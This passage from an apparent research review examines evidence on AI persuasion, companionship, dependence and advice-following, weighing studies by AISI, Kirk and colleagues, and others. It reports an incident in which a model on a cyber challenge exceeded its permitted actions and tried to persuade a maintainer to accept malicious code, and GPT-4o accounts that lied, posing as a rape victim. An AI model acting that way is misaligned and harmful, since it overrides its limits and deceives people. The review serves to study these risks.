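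Tadepalli reports that only 1.7 per cent of the voters one campaign targeted replied to its chatbot. Even if every reply had led to a conversation as persuasive as those in AISI's experiments, the average shift across all the voters texted would have been only about 0.2 points. The low reply rate is the best evidence for the attention argument, but it comes from one campaign and doesn't show whether the people who replied changed their minds.

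Tadepalli also points to covert influence campaigns run from Russia, China and Iran. In OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models, none of the five scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they had spread. Many had the AI write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Again, the operators failed to find an audience, so these campaigns are weak evidence of how persuasive the AI would have been if they had found one.

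AI can persuade people outside a paid survey when they give it their attention. Linch cites a covert experiment by researchers in Zurich on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. The accounts run by GPT-4o were more persuasive than about 98 per cent of users. They also lied freely, with one posing as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor.

Linch still places current AI somewhere between the median person and the median professional. This is compatible with AISI's results because AISI tested only one ability, while Linch is rating a much broader set that includes winning attention, building relationships and shaping mass opinion. Linch expects AI's position to change and argues in a December follow-up, *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026), that AI could soon exceed the best humans.

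Hackenburg and colleagues concede much of the critics' case, noting that exposure can matter more than persuasiveness in mass campaigns and that 14 minutes of sustained attention is hard to get outside a paid survey. Their participants had chosen to take part and didn't know the people trying to persuade them. A friend or a family doctor might do better than a debating champion. The experiments also used only text, so they don't show how AI would compare with a canvasser talking to voters in person.

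### Influence that needs only one person

Limited attention is much less of an obstacle when an AI needs to persuade only one person who is already talking to it, rather than the thousands a campaign needs to reach. The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes an incident from its own testing that summer. A model working on a cyber security challenge went beyond its permitted actions and tried to persuade the human maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code.

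In AISI's deception games, AI systems were better than humans at getting secrets out of people who had a reason to keep them. AISI doesn't appear to have published a paper on the games, and Gausen gave no figures for the size of the advantage. Extracting a secret also isn't the same as deception in Gausen's sense, which requires misinforming someone, because an AI could win such a game by asking good questions. The study is a reason to take AI-driven fraud seriously, but readers can't use it to judge how well AI deceives until AISI publishes the rules and results.

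## Do people become dependent on AI companionship and advice?

People who turn to a chatbot for comfort or advice freely give it the attention that a campaign has to win before its chatbot can persuade them. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a spring 2025 survey of 2,028 UK adults, in which 33 per cent had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, 8 per cent weekly and 4 per cent daily. Most used general-purpose products such as ChatGPT, and only 5 per cent had used an AI designed for companionship.

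The question was broad, so the 33 per cent could include both someone who once asked ChatGPT for sympathy after a bad day and someone with an AI partner. The researchers matched the sample to the census on age, gender and race, but recruited through Prolific, whose members work online and may use AI more than most people.

### Why relationships raise a different problem

Developers generally try to make an AI do what its user wants. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues argue in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* that lasting relationships with AI complicate this aim, because the user's preferences change as the relationship develops. An AI could do exactly what its user wants while teaching them to want more of its company. They use "socioaffective alignment" to mean designing AI to account for how it and its user influence each other. This involves balancing the user's immediate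 and long-term wellbeing, protecting their autonomy, and leaving room for human relationships.

In March 2024, AISI and the polling company Deltapoll surveyed 1,583 UK adults on how human-like chatbots should be. AISI's *Should AI systems behave like people?*, published that September, reported that 61 per cent opposed chatbots expressing emotions such as joy or loneliness. Sixty-five per cent opposed relationships with AI even if they had some therapeutic benefit, and 17 per cent were in favour. The later usage figures are consistent with these results, since a third of people can do something that two-thirds oppose.

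### How the researchers controlled the chatbot's warmth

To find out how a chatbot's relationship-seeking affects people, Kirk and colleagues needed to vary it without changing anything else about the chatbot. They used a steering vector because written instructions to be warm or cold weren't reliable enough, since a participant could ask the chatbot to behave differently.

A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, called activations. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to the activations at one stage of processing. If the activations are *a* and the vector is *v*, the steered model continues from *a* + *λv*, where *λ* sets the strength. A positive *λ* strengthens the trait the vector targets, and a negative *λ* reverses it.

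To find the vector, the researchers assembled about 16,000 examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. The relationship-seeking replies included humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of interest in the user, while the relationship-avoiding ones were cold and formal. The researchers then trained the vector so that adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made the relationship-avoiding ones more likely.

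The trial used five steering strengths: −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1. At 0, participants talked to Meta's open model Llama-3.1-70B without steering. In a preliminary study, 297 people rated the chatbot as steadily more relationship-seeking as the strength increased, and about equally coherent throughout. The steering was also hard to override. When simulated users asked the models to change style, those that relied on written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than 0.25.

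The vector also made the model more sycophantic. In separate tests, its sycophancy score rose from 36.9 per cent at a strength of −1.5 to 88.6 per cent at +1.5. The trial used a narrower range of strengths, but its warmer chatbots were probably also more inclined to agree with people. Some of the effects described below could therefore come from agreement or flattery rather than friendliness.

The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking on a ten-point scale. Scores rose by about 0.95 points a year, and the median 2025 model was equivalent to a strength of about 0.27. A typical commercial chatbot of that year was therefore more relationship-seeking than ordinary Llama but less so than the +0.5 version.

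### What changed over four weeks

In the main trial, 1,996 people started a four-week programme of 5- to 10-minute conversations every weekday, and 91 per cent reached the final session. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the five strengths. They also randomised the topic (personal and emotional matters, or UK policy debates) and whether the chatbot received summaries of the person's earlier conversations. In a separate study, 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions a month later, with no further contact in between.

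The table compares the two relationship-seeking strengths with the two relationship-avoiding ones. All the ratings are on 0–100 scales.

| Participants' rating | Relationship-seeking AI's lead (points) | Over the month |
|---|---|---|
| AI is engaging | +5.4 | Lead shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| AI is helpful | +0.2 (could be chance) | Difference stayed about the same |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 | Fell in all groups, faster with relationship-seeking AI |
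| Separation distress | +6.0 | Rose in all groups, faster with relationship-seeking AI |
| AI is more like a friend than a tool | +14.5 | Little change after the first week |

The chatbot's appeal and people's attachment to it both peaked at moderate warmth (about +0.5), and the most intense version put some people off.

The novelty of relationship-seeking AI also wore off, but slowly. It became less engaging by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points over the month. Relationship-avoiding AI became more engaging by slightly more than that, which accounted for about half of the narrowing in the gap between the two.

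Separation distress rose by an average of 1.9 points a week, mainly because of a jump in the final week. Each Friday, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations had finished. In the first three weeks, the conversations were due to resume on Monday. In the fourth, they ended permanently, as did a paid routine that 93 per cent of participants said they had enjoyed. The rise is therefore weak evidence that attachment was steadily building. The 6-point difference between warm and cold chatbots is much stronger evidence of attachment, because all participants faced the same ending and were randomly assigned to their chatbots.

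The researchers also tested attachment through behaviour. At the end, participants could leave immediately or spend extra time, for no extra pay, saying goodbye to the AI. About 44 per cent said goodbye, compared with 28 per cent after a single session. But on average, participants were not detectably more likely to say goodbye to relationship-seeking AI than to relationship-avoiding AI, partly because many said goodbye to the coldest version. Kirk and colleagues suggest that those people were curious how it would respond.

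### Wanting without liking

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the desire to have it again. The two usually go together, but someone with an addiction may crave a drug they no longer enjoy.

Kirk and colleagues estimated how each person's liking and wanting of the AI changed over the month. They measured liking by how likeable and engaging the person found the AI, and wanting by separation distress. They found that 23 per cent of participants came to want the AI more but like it less. The largest group, about 45 per cent, came to both want and like it more.

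To show how much the type of AI mattered, the researchers calculated a "number needed to harm", which is the number of people who must be exposed to something for one extra person to show the harmful outcome. It equals 1 divided by the difference in risk between two groups.

About 4 more people in every 100 showed the pattern with relationship-seeking AI than with relationship-avoiding AI, or one more person in every 23. The difference was about 9 in every 100, or one in 11, between relationship-seeking AI that discussed emotional matters and relationship-avoiding AI that discussed politics. The earlier version gave similar figures of one in 20 and one in 12.

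These numbers also imply that roughly a fifth of the people who talked to a cold, formal chatbot showed the same pattern, so most cases can't be due to the chatbot's warmth. The classification also ignores the size of the changes, so a person whose enjoyment fell slightly counts the same as one who came to dislike the AI. A further analysis that accounted for size found a wider gap between wanting and liking in the companionship conditions, which makes the difference between conditions more credible than the headline 23 per cent.

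### Did the conversations do people any good?

People felt slightly more positive (by about 3 points) just after talking to relationship-seeking AI than after talking to the colder versions, but the benefit faded over the month. There was no detectable effect on emotional health (depression, anxiety and general wellbeing combined) or social health (loneliness and social connection combined).

The estimated effect on emotional health was −0.02 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.06. A standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from one another, so a large average effect in either direction is unlikely. This is evidence against both the claim that AI companionship relieves loneliness and the claim that a month of it makes the average person ill.

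People who discussed emotional matters finished with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.09 standard deviations. To find out whether emotional conversations had hurt people or political ones had helped them, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with people who had a single session. Only the politics group looked different, with better emotional health. They suggest that people who have emotional conversations miss a benefit they could have gained otherwise, rather than being directly harmed.

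The size of the political benefit is uncertain because the latest version appears to contain an error. It gives 0.09 standard deviations with an interval from 0.08 to 0.25, but an estimate like this should lie near the middle of its interval, at about 0.16. The earlier version gave 0.16 with the same interval, so that is probably the correct figure.

The comparison between the long and short studies is weaker than the others because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to one or the other. They recruited both groups from the same pool and adjusted for people's health at the start. But people willing to commit to four weeks of daily sessions may differ from those who sign up for a single session in ways the adjustment doesn't capture.

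### Is this dependence?

The trial did not measure whether people struggled to stop or carried on despite harm, which is what dependence usually means. The researchers paid people to return each day, so their attendance is not evidence of compulsion. The 23 per cent showed a combination of two trends over four weeks, which is not a clinical diagnosis, and the trial was too short to show whether any of them later developed a problem.

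There is better evidence that the AI changed what people wanted. After a month, participants who talked to relationship-seeking AI rated their likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future 5.8 points higher than those who talked to colder versions. Discussing emotional topics added 7.4 points compared with discussing politics. A single session had no detectable effect a month later. The month-long results support the central concern of socioaffective alignment, because people's later preferences depended partly on which AI they happened to be given. However, participants only reported their intentions, and nobody checked whether they acted on them.

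A month of using relationship-seeking AI also raised people's ratings of how conscious AI in general seems by 11 points, and of how conscious it actually is by 4.9 points. Most people still thought AI was not conscious.

Some groups became more attached than others. Heavy AI users reported 11.4 points more separation distress than people who had rarely or never used AI. People with poorer social health found the chatbot less engaging but were more interested in AI companionship afterwards. However, none of the 104 tests for group differences clearly showed that any group responded especially strongly to the companion-like conditions. The trial therefore shows who tends to get attached to chatbots in general, but it doesn't identify who is most at risk from companion-like ones.

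The results may not carry over to companion products. Llama-3.1-70B was already an old model by the end of 2025, and participants typed to it for only a few minutes a day. A companion app can offer a voice, a consistent character and unlimited time, and its users have chosen to use it. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of people who use AI companions, describes users who repeatedly took personal problems to the AI and became upset when its behaviour towards them changed. One was sad to be confiding in an AI because "it feels like I have no one else". These accounts are much closer to what people usually mean by dependence, but they can't show whether the AI made people isolated or they turned to it because they already were.

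### Following an AI's advice

People also rely on chatbots when making decisions. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 UK adults to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a personal issue about health, careers or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies and interests. About 95 per cent of participants returned two to three weeks later to report what they had done.

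Of those who discussed a personal issue, 75.6 per cent said they had followed the AI's advice. In the control group, which discussed hobbies, 59.5 per cent said they had followed its suggestions. People followed high-stakes advice about as often as low-stakes advice, and 62 per cent of those with the most severe problems said they had followed the advice.

Luettgau and colleagues treat these rates as surprisingly high. But nobody in the trial received advice from a person, so the trial doesn't show that people defer to AI more than to a friend or a doctor. The rates are also self-reported, and some participants may have exaggerated to seem cooperative.

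The advice was mostly safe. A filter checked every reply and replaced those it judged harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful message. Ordinary chatbots may not have such a filter, and the participants came from the general population rather than from people in crisis.

Discussing a personal issue left people slightly worse off immediately afterwards than discussing hobbies did, by 0.09 on the researchers' wellbeing scale. By the follow-up, the difference had disappeared (−0.02, interval −0.07 to 0.04). Depression or anxiety symptoms worsened meaningfully in 6 to 8 per cent of participants, at similar rates whatever they had discussed.

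The paper's full title adds that the advice "does not improve their well-being", but the trial found only that it was no better than a chat about hobbies. Every participant talked to an AI, so the trial didn't test whether AI advice is better than no conversation. People who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't, but the same was true of people who followed suggestions about hobbies. Those who were ready to make a change may have been more likely both to act and to feel better.

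Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, cite the advice trial in arguing that AI companies should offer an optional mode trained for long-term wellbeing. They say the usual method of training on people's immediate preferences favours pleasing replies over helpful ones. The trial offers only limited support for this argument, because it didn't compare models trained in different ways. The steering-vector trial is more relevant, because relationship-seeking AI's lead in engagingness fell from 11 points after one conversation to 4 points after twenty. A developer who relied on first impressions would therefore overestimate how much people value warmth.

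### Repeated use and personalisation

The evidence so far suggests that personalising a chatbot has small effects on dependence, as it does on political persuasion. In the steering-vector trial, memory of earlier conversations had no detectable effect on how appealing people found the AI or on their health, though it made the AI seem about 3 points more like a friend. In the advice trial, giving GPT-4o personal details raised the share of people who followed its advice from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent.

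Google DeepMind researchers tested personalisation more directly in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026). The study analysed 992 people who discussed their relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group used a chatbot with memory of previous sessions, another used one with a user profile based on a long survey, and a third used one with neither. Iason Gabriel, who co-authored the socioaffective alignment paper, also worked on this study.

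Over the five days, people felt closer to the chatbot, found it more useful and became more willing to take its advice. Closeness and perceived usefulness rose at about the same rate with or without personalisation. People with a personalised chatbot were less willing to take its advice at first. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the instructions for personalising its replies may have caused this, because even the memory group was less willing, and their chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day.

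The researchers conclude that repeated exposure mattered more than personalisation. But the trial randomised personalisation and not exposure, since everyone had the same number of sessions. The analysis also included only people who completed all five days, and those who disliked the chatbot may have been more likely to drop out.

Five days may also be too short to see the novelty wear off. Closeness grew in this study, but in the AISI trial people felt less understood by the AI as the weeks passed. The studies also used different models, topics and questions, so their different lengths are only one possible explanation for the contrast.

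All three trials tested fairly limited personalisation. A commercial assistant may draw on years of conversations, emails and documents, so its effects could be larger.

After five days in the DeepMind study, participants in the memory and unpersonalised groups were less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice than they had been at the start. Those whose chatbot used the survey profile showed no such drop in comfort with asking friends or experts.

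*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and Maes, 2026) describes a similar shift in a study conducted with OpenAI. After 28 days of five-minute conversations about personal issues, people's preference for seeking support from humans had fallen by 10.3 per cent and their preference for AI had risen by 11.6 per cent.

These shifts could matter more than sadness at losing a chatbot, because they concern whether AI replaces human support. But they are changes in what people say they would prefer. In AISI's month-long trial, relationship-seeking AI had no detectable effect on loneliness or social connection. A growing preference for AI may therefore not lead people to spend less time with each other, or the effect may take longer than a month to appear.
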